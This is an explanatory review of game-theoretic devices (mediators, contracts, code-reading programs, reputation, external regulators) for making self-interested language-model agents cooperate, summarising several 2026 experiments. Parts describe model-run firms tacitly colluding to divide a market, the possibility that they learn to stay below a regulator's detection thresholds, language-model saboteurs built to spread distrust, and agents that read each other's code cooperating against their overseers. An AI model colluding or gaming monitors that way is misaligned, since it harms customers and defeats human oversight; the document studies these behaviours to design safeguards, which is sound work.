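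Mediation requires little observation, because the mediator makes the moves itself and only has to know who has delegated. It also requires only modest knowledge, since the designer has to know which outcome all the players prefer but not by how much. It relies heavily on commitment, because the mediator has to follow its published plan. Enforcement means preventing players from taking back a move they have delegated. The mediator is not independent if a player can bribe it to defect on that player's behalf while it controls the other player's move.

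### Contracts

Suppose the players sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| First player defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant while the contract is in force, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Any payment above 1, the gain from defecting, has the same effect. If an adjudicator detects defection only with probability *p*, then *p* times the payment has to exceed 1, as with a fine. Unlike a fine, the payment goes to the victim, which gives the victim a reason to report both real and invented defections.

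Unlike the other devices, contracts can create payoffs that were not available before. For example, suppose one agent earns 1 from its own work and nothing from helping a second agent, which would gain 10 from the help. Without payments, the first agent does not help. If the second agent promises to pay the first 5 for helping, both end up with 5.

These advantages depend on all six assumptions. Somebody must know the gain from defecting to set a large enough payment. An adjudicator must establish who defected, and somebody must collect the payment from a party that owns at least 1.5. The enforcer must apply the terms even when waiving them would be easier, and it must have no private arrangement with either player. The contract must also cover every way of defecting, because the players are free to use any it omits.

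#### Why unilateral promises can fail

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that rational players can fail to arrange payments that would support cooperation, even when promises are binding and everyone knows all the payoffs. In their model, each player announces what it will pay the other for each combination of moves, without needing the other's consent, and then they play the game.

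The main example is a prisoner's dilemma about a public good. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. Both players get 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing becomes weakly dominant, which seems to solve the problem.

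But each player could gain by making a different promise. Suppose the second player keeps its promise and the first instead promises to pay the second 1.1 for every contribution, whether its own or the second's. The first player now does best not to contribute, whatever the second does. The second does best to contribute, because that leaves it with 0.1 instead of 0. The first player gets 2.9 instead of the 2 it would have had under the original promises, and total welfare falls from 4 to 3. The efficient promises are therefore not an equilibrium. Jackson and Wilkie prove that every equilibrium of this example is inefficient, because each player can get close to 3 through its own promises, and no outcome gives both of them 3.

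Tewolde and colleagues cite this as showing that unilateral promises do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the result depends on the payoffs. In the public-good example, a player that does not contribute can get the other to contribute for a small payment. With the payoffs used above, a player must pay slightly more than 1 for the other's cooperation and is left with slightly less than 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie's own criterion then barely allows cooperation.

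Where promises fail, Jackson and Wilkie expect institutions to appear, such as limits on which contracts are allowed, third parties that hold deposits, and binding adjudication. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient outcomes of a certain type than players who announce them simultaneously. Tewolde and colleagues require every player to accept a contract before it takes effect, so no player can impose a promise that changes the game in its own favour.

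### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents may be able to make binding commitments without a court or a mediator by showing each other their code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program, which *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces to a 1984 paper by McAfee, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two copies of it get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the two copies are in equilibrium.

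This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect. Later researchers looked for programs that respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written.

One solution, developed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), is a program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. No opponent can exploit it, provided that the proof system proves only true statements. When the program meets its own copy, each seems to need a proof that the other has already found a proof. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows how they can still cooperate. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be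 true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. In this case, if "both programs cooperate" is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The statement is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate if their searches are long enough.

A program's default move, the one it makes when it finds no proof, affects the outcome. A cautious program defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, while a trusting one cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled how these two play against each other. The cautious program defects and the trusting one cooperates, so the trusting one gets the worst payoff in the game.

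Another solution is to run the other program and copy what it does. Two programs that simulate each other could run forever, so in *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) has the program cooperate with a small probability and simulate the other program the rest of the time. Two such programs always cooperate, because some program in the chain of simulations eventually cooperates without simulating, and each program above it copies that move. If the small probability is 5%, a program that always defects gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 against it, well below the 2 from mutual cooperation. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that simulation depends only on how a program behaves, so an extra comment in its code makes no difference. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs based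 on simulation can also cooperate with programs based on proof.

#### How much the agents must reveal

Real AI agents seldom see each other's full code, and even if they did, they couldn't predict a large model's next move by reading its weights. Duclaux and colleagues prove that cooperation disappears if both players have "undetectable deviations", meaning that each can always substitute a program that looks the same to its opponent but makes a different move. The pure equilibria then have the same outcomes as those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent beforehand therefore helps only if the agent can't tell the test from the real encounter.

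Duclaux and colleagues also calculated how much information about an opponent is enough for cooperation. They matched eight simple programs in a prisoner's dilemma and varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity a signal removed. In simulated populations where successful programs became more common, cooperation appeared abruptly as the signal improved. When the signal was about behaviour and programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure of facing a suitable partner, every population ended in defection with 47% of the uncertainty removed and in full cooperation with 48% removed. When programs had to be only 50% sure, the threshold was 14%. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact figures depend on a small set of toy programs, so they are a poor guide to how much language-model agents would have to reveal.

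In program equilibrium, agents read each other's code instead of observing each other's conduct, and their commitments execute automatically, without an outside enforcer. Someone still has to guarantee that the code an agent shows is the code it runs. Independence is a particular concern because agents that can read each other's code can also cooperate against the people overseeing them.

#### Threats

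Players who can use programs to commit to cooperation can also use them to make threats. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates 60% of the time with an opponent whose code guarantees cooperation in return, and always defects against any other opponent. The opponent gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 by accepting and at most 1 by refusing, while the player making the threat gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 if the opponent accepts. This is an equilibrium if the opponent's program cooperates only with that exact program and defects against all others.

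Carrying out the threat would hurt both players, since each would get 1. The threat is believable because a program does not back down, as a person might. If both players submit such demands, both programs defect. Reading code therefore helps agents keep promises but not choose which ones to make, and it may benefit whoever commits first.

### One theorem for four devices

Tewolde and colleagues cover repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts in one theorem. If every player strictly prefers some outcome of a one-off game to one of its equilibria, then adding any of the four devices produces a game with a subgame perfect equilibrium that gives the players the preferred outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, the probability of another round must be high enough, and the reputation system must also report on partners' earlier partners.

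The proof uses a version of grim trigger for each device. Each player does its part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, all players return to the original equilibrium. With mediators and contracts, the threat also applies to how the players choose the rules. They propose and approve only a suitable mediator or contract, and go back to defecting if another one wins.

Some familiar devices fail this test. Non-binding conversation before the game does not help, and neither does a third party that only recommends cooperation, because defection still gives each player a higher payoff. A public commitment by one player to cooperate also fails, since the other then gets 3 by defecting. The devices that work either make a player's treatment depend on what it does or attach payments to its moves.

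The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. In the social dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues study, everyone defecting and rejecting any contract is still an equilibrium, because a player that expects the others to ignore the device gains nothing by using it alone. The theorem also does not rank the devices, although they differed greatly in effectiveness when language models used them.

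The theorem also does not determine which good outcome the players reach. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price between $2 and $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2. A seller earns more by undercutting the other by a dollar at any price above $2, so both end up at $2. Both would earn more if they matched at $3, $4 or $5, and the theorem supports all three outcomes.

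Somebody therefore has to choose the contract or the mediator's plan. In the method Tewolde and colleagues use, each agent proposes one, agents vote to approve as many proposals as they like, and only the winner takes effect. If all the proposals remained available, agents could fail to cooperate because they had picked different versions of nearly the same contract. Voting prevents this, but it gives power to whoever writes the most acceptable proposal. The theorem also covers only the players' payoffs. For example, two sellers benefit from agreeing to charge $5, but their customers don't.

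### Mediating the choice of agents

Before any agents meet, companies decide which agents to send, and this choice can be a social dilemma too. Madmon and Tennenholtz's position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* proposes to mediate it. The players in this game are the people and companies that choose an agent's model, prompts and tools. They respond to money, so the proposal avoids much of the doubt about whether AI systems have incentives.

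In the first example, two companies deploy agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second company can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The expensive models create more value to share, but the dominant strategy is the cheap model for the first company and the cheap model with the tool for the second. Each company then gets a payoff of 3.90. If both used expensive models without the tool, the first would get 3.91 and the second 4.23.

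If a platform banned the tool, both companies would choose the cheap model and get 4.62 and 3.85, which would raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47. But the second company would lose 0.05, so it would have a reason to oppose the ban. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can leave some parties worse off, including toolmakers who are not players in the game, and suggest that designers could require that nobody loses.

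Payments are more flexible than bans, and sometimes the platform never has to make them. Suppose two companies are choosing a format for their agents' messages. They get 5 and 3 if both use ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both use a structured format, and −2 each if the formats differ. The platform promises 8 to whichever company uses ordinary language while the other does not. Ordinary language is now dominant for both companies, so both choose it and the platform pays nothing. This works only if the companies believe that the platform would pay. The promise costs nothing only because both companies using ordinary language was already an equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so the platform would have to pay for it every time.

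Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from bargaining between language models to calculate what mediation could achieve. Two users each chose one of 13 models, and the payoffs were the models' average results across many bargaining situations. Restricting both users to a selection of Google's Gemini models raised total welfare by about 11% compared with the original equilibrium. Recommending pairs of models, and giving users vouchers if both followed the recommendation, raised it by about 30%, at an expected cost of about 10% of the original welfare.

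The researchers computed these gains from a known payoff table and did not test them on real users. The restriction works only if the platform also excludes one older Gemini model. If that model stays available, there is another equilibrium in which both users choose it, and welfare is lower than with no restriction. A platform that misjudged the payoffs could therefore reduce welfare. Madmon and Tennenholtz take seriously the objection that markets may correct themselves and that intervention can discourage innovation. In response, they call for methods to determine when mediation is needed, which would require evidence about payoffs that platforms may not have.

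## What happened when language-model agents were given these devices

Theory shows that selfish players can cooperate with the help of repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts, but not that language models will. Three groups of researchers tested such devices on language models in 2026. A device called a mediator ranked first or second in each group's tests, while contracts ranged from the best device to slightly worse than having no device.

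### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, the three-player pool and a trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares. But the second player can get 20 by keeping everything, so a rational investor holds back and each ends up with 4.

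The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own total points. They left out the names of the games and gave the moves neutral labels so that a model could not just recite a textbook answer. The models played in every combination three times and made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

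With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds. With mediators and contracts, the models voted on the designs and could use only the winner. The researchers' software then carried out the mediator's plan or transferred the contract's payments. Observation, commitment and enforcement were therefore perfect, which they would not be in a real market.

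The table puts all payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates.

| Device | Average of four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Three-player pool | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | – |
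| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Mediators and contracts did equally well in the prisoner's dilemma, but contracts did much better in the pool, probably because a single player can spoil mediation by not delegating, whereas a contract that pays contributors gives each player its own reason to contribute. All three players had to sign the contract first, but they usually did.

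The models were fairly good at designing rules. In the pool, 94% of the contracts they proposed made contributing at least a weakly dominant strategy. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70% to 90% of the time, so a group often needed only one competent designer.

The weaker models had more trouble using the rules. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably delegate to the winning mediator, which is the main reason mediators scored below contracts. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its dominant move but then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". It scored 0.24 with mediators, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86.

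### Selection among models

These averages treat all six models as equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users switch to the models that score better. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share of the population grew or shrank depending on how its payoff against the current mix compared with the other models' payoffs.

Suppose that half the agents in a prisoner's dilemma always delegate to a suitable mediator and half always defect. A delegator gets 2 against another delegator and 1 against a defector, so it averages 1.5. A defector gets 1 against everyone. At the researchers' learning rate of 0.1, the delegators' share therefore rises from 50% to about 51.2% in one step. Without a mediator, if the delegators cooperate instead, they average 1 while defectors average 2, so the cooperators die out.

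Selection strengthens whatever behavior the rules reward. Without a device, the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the population moved away from GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average rose to 0.99 or more. Repetition achieved this even though it needs neither a trusted third party nor anyone to collect payments.

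In one simulation of the pool with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff but finished with the second-lowest, presumably because the partners it had profited from became rare.

The simulation changes only each model's share of the population, and the models themselves do not learn. The result also depends on users being able to see which models score better and switch freely. An open market will probably always contain some weak, outdated or faulty agents, so the averages before selection may be a better guide to what a designer would see at first.

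### Longer records, less cooperation

The researchers could not run the selection test for reputation, because partners change every round and no payoff belongs to a particular pairing. Reputation was also the least effective device before selection. The models cooperated even less when they could see the records of a partner's earlier partners, although this information should in theory help them tell punishers from cheats.

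When the models saw only each partner's own record in the prisoner's dilemma, their average payoff rose from 1.32 to 1.54 as the chance of another round fell from 90% to 70%. This is the opposite of what theory predicts, since a shorter expected future should make cooperation harder.

The models punished defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they did not reward cooperation, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Under the reputation device, the models expressed doubt about other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly, and that a few defectors can undermine cooperation across the whole group when partners keep changing.

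### A marketplace with saboteurs

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a wider range of devices in a more realistic setting. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents traded three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could make only one of the goods. Making a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either other good raised it by 3. An agent that made two units and swapped them for one unit of each other good gained 6 − 2 = 4. Without trade, it could gain nothing. The agents bartered directly, and an agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

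The researchers told each agent that it had no loyalty to the others and should maximise its own utility. Agents could always send messages, and they saw a record of their past dealings with each partner, so the talk-only condition already included repetition and a private kind of reputation. Each of the other seven conditions added a device.

In round 51, the researchers added 4 saboteurs programmed to cheat in every trade. The number rose to 8 in round 101 and 16 in round 151, when saboteurs made up 47% of the market. Welfare in the table is the average honest agent's utility, added up over the rounds.

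| Device added | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 1556 |
| Freedom to drop and add trading partners | 339 | 1352 |
| Regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 1288 |
| None (talk alone) | 318 | 1209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 1105 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | 189 | 685 |

If both sides delegated a trade to the mediator, it carried out the exchange and neither side could cheat. Delegating cost nothing, and agents did it for 57.8% of trades. The mediator was the only device under which honest agents did better in each successive period as the number of saboteurs grew. The regulator produced less welfare than the mediator but spread it more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was 0.068 with the regulator and 0.221 with the mediator.

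In the complaints court, an agent paid 1 to file a complaint. A guilty defendant paid 5, of which the victim received 3. With costly sanctions, an agent could spend 1 of its own utility to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen attribute both failures to agents' reluctance to pay for punishment that benefits everybody. This cannot be the whole explanation, because even before any saboteurs arrived, welfare was 35% lower with the court and 41% lower with sanctions than with talk alone. If agents had simply left the devices unused, welfare should have been about the same. Perhaps they spent a lot on punishing each other, or the extra options distracted them from trading.

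Chance may also have affected the results, because the researchers ran each condition only once, with a single model. Some of the mediator's advantage may come from good advice in the instructions, which described delegation as the agent's "strongest tool against defection" and gave a safe sample design for a mediator, which cancels a trade unless both sides delegate.

### Contracts that traders avoided

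Agents made only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 8,330 under mediation and 12,563 with talk alone. Each contract covered a single exchange, and agents had to propose, review and sign it before delivering. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents refused 723 and let 725 expire unanswered. Of the 3,330 that came due, one party broke 708, or 21.3%. Only about 54% of proposed contracts ended in delivery.

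Honest traders had little reason to use this process. They could deal directly with partners they already knew, and Ng and Shen report that agents saw the penalty clause as a risk to themselves. A broken contract made both victims and offenders warier of signing another.

The penalty was also the same for every contract. An agent that broke one paid its victim 6, twice the value of one unit. That deters an agent only if it would gain less than 6 by withholding goods. An agent that could exchange three withheld units elsewhere for three it needed would gain 9. No penalty could deter the saboteurs, which were programmed to cheat regardless of what they lost. They probably account for many of the breaches, but not for the whole failure, since contracts were already doing worse than talk alone in the first 50 rounds.

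With contracts, the number of trades fell far more than welfare, which was only 6.5% lower than with talk alone, so the trades must have been worth more on average. With one run per condition, this difference is weak evidence that contracts made the agents worse off, but it suggests that they did not help.

### Sabotage of the mediated market

The saboteurs in the main comparison followed a fixed program. Ng and Shen then used language models to look for more effective saboteurs, revising the instructions over several versions. The most damaging version spread distrust between honest traders and made offers in bad faith. Between rounds 51 and 100, honest agents traded with each other 28.5% less than they did when the saboteurs followed the fixed program. Over the whole run, their welfare was 13.3% lower, at 1350. Honest agents that still trusted each other enough to agree on a trade could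 complete it safely through the mediator.

The 13.3% loss is a rough figure. An early version of the language-model saboteurs raised honest agents' welfare by 14%. The researchers think these saboteurs accidentally gave the others more opportunities to trade, but welfare may also vary this much between single runs. If it does, the 13.3% loss could be partly noise, while the mediator's 29% lead over talk alone is still fairly convincing.

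Ng and Shen call a device robust if honest agents do better in a market with it than in one without it when the strongest attack is used against both. They tested the improved saboteurs only on the mediated market, so they can't make that comparison. The mediated market survived, but a market with talk alone might have survived too.

### Advice and one-sided promises

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, presented games to models as stories instead of bare payoffs. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 two-player scenarios. In one scenario, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The same model played both players, reading the story from each side in turn and choosing a move for each. Across 15 models, the choices led to the best total outcome 61% of the time.

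In the prisoner's dilemmas among these stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time without any device. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, about 91% of the games ended in mutual defection. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated on both sides in 98% of the stories, but almost never did so with the payoffs alone. A device tested on bare payoffs therefore starts from a much lower level of cooperation than one tested on realistic cases.

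The researchers then tested five interventions on six models by adding a few sentences to the stories. The baseline was 62%. The mediator added 31 percentage points, the contract added 3, and messages, payments and penalties fell in between.

In the added text, a respected mediator recommends the cooperative move but does not play on anyone's behalf. In theory, a recommendation alone does not change what a selfish player does in a prisoner's dilemma, but the models largely followed this one. The recommended move was usually the one the researchers counted as correct. The result is good evidence that models take advice from a source presented as trustworthy, but not that they understand what they gain by delegating.

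The contract is also unusual because, as worded, the other party has legally bound itself to cooperate, while nothing binds the player reading it. This matters most in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose each driver gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A driver who is sure the other will swerve does best to go straight, getting 3 instead of 2.

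The researchers told each driver that the other would swerve, and both often went straight. Crashes rose from 6% of these games to 38% with contracts and 26% with non-binding messages, because each driver relied on a promise that the other did not keep. An enforced contract between both drivers would have prevented the crashes, as would a single binding promise, since only one driver could then have gone straight.

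### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same names for different devices.

| | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Moves for the players who delegate | Payments that all players accept and software collects |
| Ng and Shen | Completes a trade if both sides delegate it | A separate agreement for each trade, with a fixed penalty |
| Cobben and colleagues | Recommends a move | A promise that binds only the other player |

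Friction explains much of why contracts helped less in the marketplace than in the four dilemmas. Players in the dilemmas chose one contract and signed it once, while traders needed a new one for every trade and could refuse it or let it lapse at any stage. Traders could also go back to a familiar partner, whereas a player who refused a contract in a one-off dilemma could expect mutual defection. A designer who adds contracts to a market that already works should therefore expect less benefit and keep the procedure short.

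Devices also have to be easy to understand. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but one who goes for it alone does badly. Both hunting the stag is already an equilibrium, so each player only needs confidence that the other will do it. The average payoff, out of a possible 5, was 3.67 without a device, 4.71 with a mediator and 4.33 with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B averaged only about 3.5 with contracts, perhaps because the payments complicated a simple problem.

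The strongest models in these studies date from late 2025, and newer ones may handle such rules better. That would reduce mistakes like GPT-4o's random moves, but it would not correct a penalty that is too small. More capable agents may also be better at finding what a contract leaves out.

Preventing cheating worked better than pricing it mainly where the price was wrong or some players ignored it. The marketplace mediator made cheating impossible in the trades it handled, so nobody had to estimate the gain from cheating, and even a saboteur could not cheat in those trades. In the four dilemmas, where software collected every payment and the players could set the amounts themselves, pricing worked at least as well as prevention. After selection, players reached full cooperation with either device.

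Tewolde and colleagues and Ng and Shen told their agents to pursue their own payoffs, so the agents' responsiveness to incentives was partly built into the experiments. The results show that many models can work out when cooperation raises their payoff, and in the four dilemmas the models most often justified their moves by self-interest. They do not settle whether an agent without such an instruction would care about a payment or a penalty. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, the prospect of an outcome they preferred did not improve the models' work. The results therefore apply most directly to agents whose users tell them to earn or save as much as they can, such as agents that trade or negotiate.

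## Sanctions, prevention and the honesty of the enforcer

In Ng and Shen's marketplace, a complaints court and costly sanctions both left honest agents worse off than talk alone. Punishment by other players is also vulnerable to second-order free riding. Punishing lowers a player's own payoff, so each would rather leave it to somebody else, and offenders may go unpunished.

### Who pays for punishment

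*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle this problem. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose one of two groups, got 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool. The pool grew by 60% before the group's members shared it equally. In one of the groups, members could respond to each other's contributions by spending a token to give another member one token or take away three. The agents could see the previous five rounds but could not talk to each other, and the researchers shuffled their names every round.

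Suppose all seven join the group with sanctions. A member that contributes nothing keeps 20 tokens but gives up its share of what they would have earned, 20 × 1.6 / 7 or about 4.6, so it gains about 15.4. Another member can make this unprofitable by spending 6 tokens to take away 18. If the offender then contributes fully, every other member gains 4.6 per round. The punisher needs two rounds to recover its 6 tokens, while the five bystanders gain from the start without spending anything. In the last round, nobody has a selfish reason to punish.

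An agent could earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody did.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
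| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The four ordinary models contributed about 15 tokens on average. The o-series models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed about 9.5. People in the 2006 experiment that the researchers copied contributed 18.3, and by the end nearly all of them had moved to the group with sanctions.

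People punished more often than they rewarded, by about five to three. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, so the models that cooperated did so largely without deterrence. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and had the highest payoff. The o3-mini agents at high effort would each have earned about 47.5 tokens from contributions alone, but they ended up with 37 each, less than if they had all done nothing. Punishment presumably accounts for the difference, since each token spent on it destroys four in total.

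These results cover models from 2024 and early 2025. All the reasoning models came from one developer, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were each run only once. Newer reasoning models cooperated readily in Tewolde and colleagues' dilemmas once a contract or mediator made it in their interest. Reasoning therefore probably does not make models uncooperative in general. It may instead make them better at detecting when an arrangement relies on somebody volunteering to accept a loss.

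### A regulator outside the agents

People often solve the second-order problem by paying someone to punish. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar solution for AI agents. The regulator is a program that runs outside the agents and follows a public document called the manifest. The manifest contains a graph whose points are the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and whose arrows are the permitted moves between them. Each arrow specifies which violation triggers it, what evidence counts and what penalty follows. One part of the program, the Oracle, checks public data for violations. Another part, the Controller, imposes only the penalties listed in the manifest and records every step in a permanent log.

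The rules follow a grammar that Crawford and Ostrom published in 1995. A complete rule specifies who must or must not do what, under which conditions, and the penalty for breaking it, which is the "or else". Pierucci and colleagues regard a prohibition in a prompt as a rule that lacks the "or else" and that an agent may override when it interferes with the agent's aims.

They also argue that a regulator is easier to check than the agents it governs. Two agents that behave well separately may behave badly together, so an inspector of 100 agents would have to examine 4,950 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. To check the regulator, the inspector needs to examine the graph only once, to confirm that it covers the relevant conduct and that every sanction exceeds the gain from breaking the rule.

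This understates the designer's work, because the designer still needs to know the payoffs. The gain from breaking a rule depends on what the agents can do, so a new agent with a new ability can make an approved sanction too small. The proof that no agent gains by deviating also considers only one agent deviating at a time, so it does not rule out collusion.

### How a penalty escalates

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, applies the regulator to collusion between firms. It uses a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms run by language models make the same two products. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, but the product that is cheaper for one firm to make is more expensive for the other.

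The experiment is modelled on a market in which the price of each product is $100 minus half the total quantity. In equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of the other. The price is about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If each firm makes 60 units of its cheap product and stays out of the other market, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800, a gain of $356 at their customers' expense. Either firm could gain another $200 for one round by entering the other's market, but the rival could retaliate later. Repetition can therefore sustain collusion the same way it sustains cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

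Suppose the two firms start dividing the market in this way.

1. The Oracle calculates from the published quantities that each product has only one seller. It opens a case under the rule that firms must choose their quantities independently.
2. The Controller confirms that the graph contains an arrow from active to warned for this violation, then moves the firms along it. A warning costs nothing, but both firms see it in their next prompt. In one run, a notice in round 5 put both firms under review until round 11 and advised them to diversify.
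3. If they carry on, the Controller fines them 35% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The rate rises to 75% and then 100% for further violations. One GPT-5 Mini firm had paid $3,028 by round 25.
4. If the coordination persists, the Controller can suspend a firm, which then produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
5. A firm that competes for two rounds earns a credit, which it can spend to lower its fine by one level. Relief also requires that the larger seller of a product has no more than about 77% of sales.

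The first fine would take $630 from a firm earning $1,800. A firm gains $356 by dividing the market, so this fine deters a profit-maximising firm only if the chance of incurring it is at least 56%. At the top rate, a 20% chance is enough.

### The market experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this regulator with no governance and with a written prohibition in the prompt. They paired each of three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a copy of itself and with each of the others. Each of the six pairings played 15 runs under each condition, for 90 runs per condition. They prompted each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The firms could not communicate, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history and could keep notes.

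The researchers measured how far a single seller dominated each product and how far each firm specialised in one product. They compared both measures with their equilibrium values and combined the results into a score from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. In the example above, it rises from 0.54 in equilibrium to 1 when the firms divide the market. This is an excess of 86%, above the 80% threshold for severe collusion.

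| | No governance | Written prohibition | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Excess specialisation, more specialised firm | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

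The regulator lowered the score for all six combinations of models. The prohibition had mixed effects. The average score for two Grok-4 Fast firms fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but for two GPT-5 Mini firms it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The prohibition's text banned colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms. It also told them to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit, so a model that had found market division profitable received conflicting instructions.

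The regulator acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so most firms changed course after a violation instead of being deterred from one. Its notices also gave firms their current standing and advice on how to recover every round, which the written prohibition did not. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of repeated, specific advice. The researchers had also tuned the penalties in earlier runs, whereas the prohibition was a single fixed text.

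The score uses the same kind of data as the regulator, so a firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would look competitive while keeping prices high. The fall in profit suggests that the firms gave up some of their gains, but part of the fall is the fines themselves. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to exploit fixed thresholds and propose searching for such loopholes.

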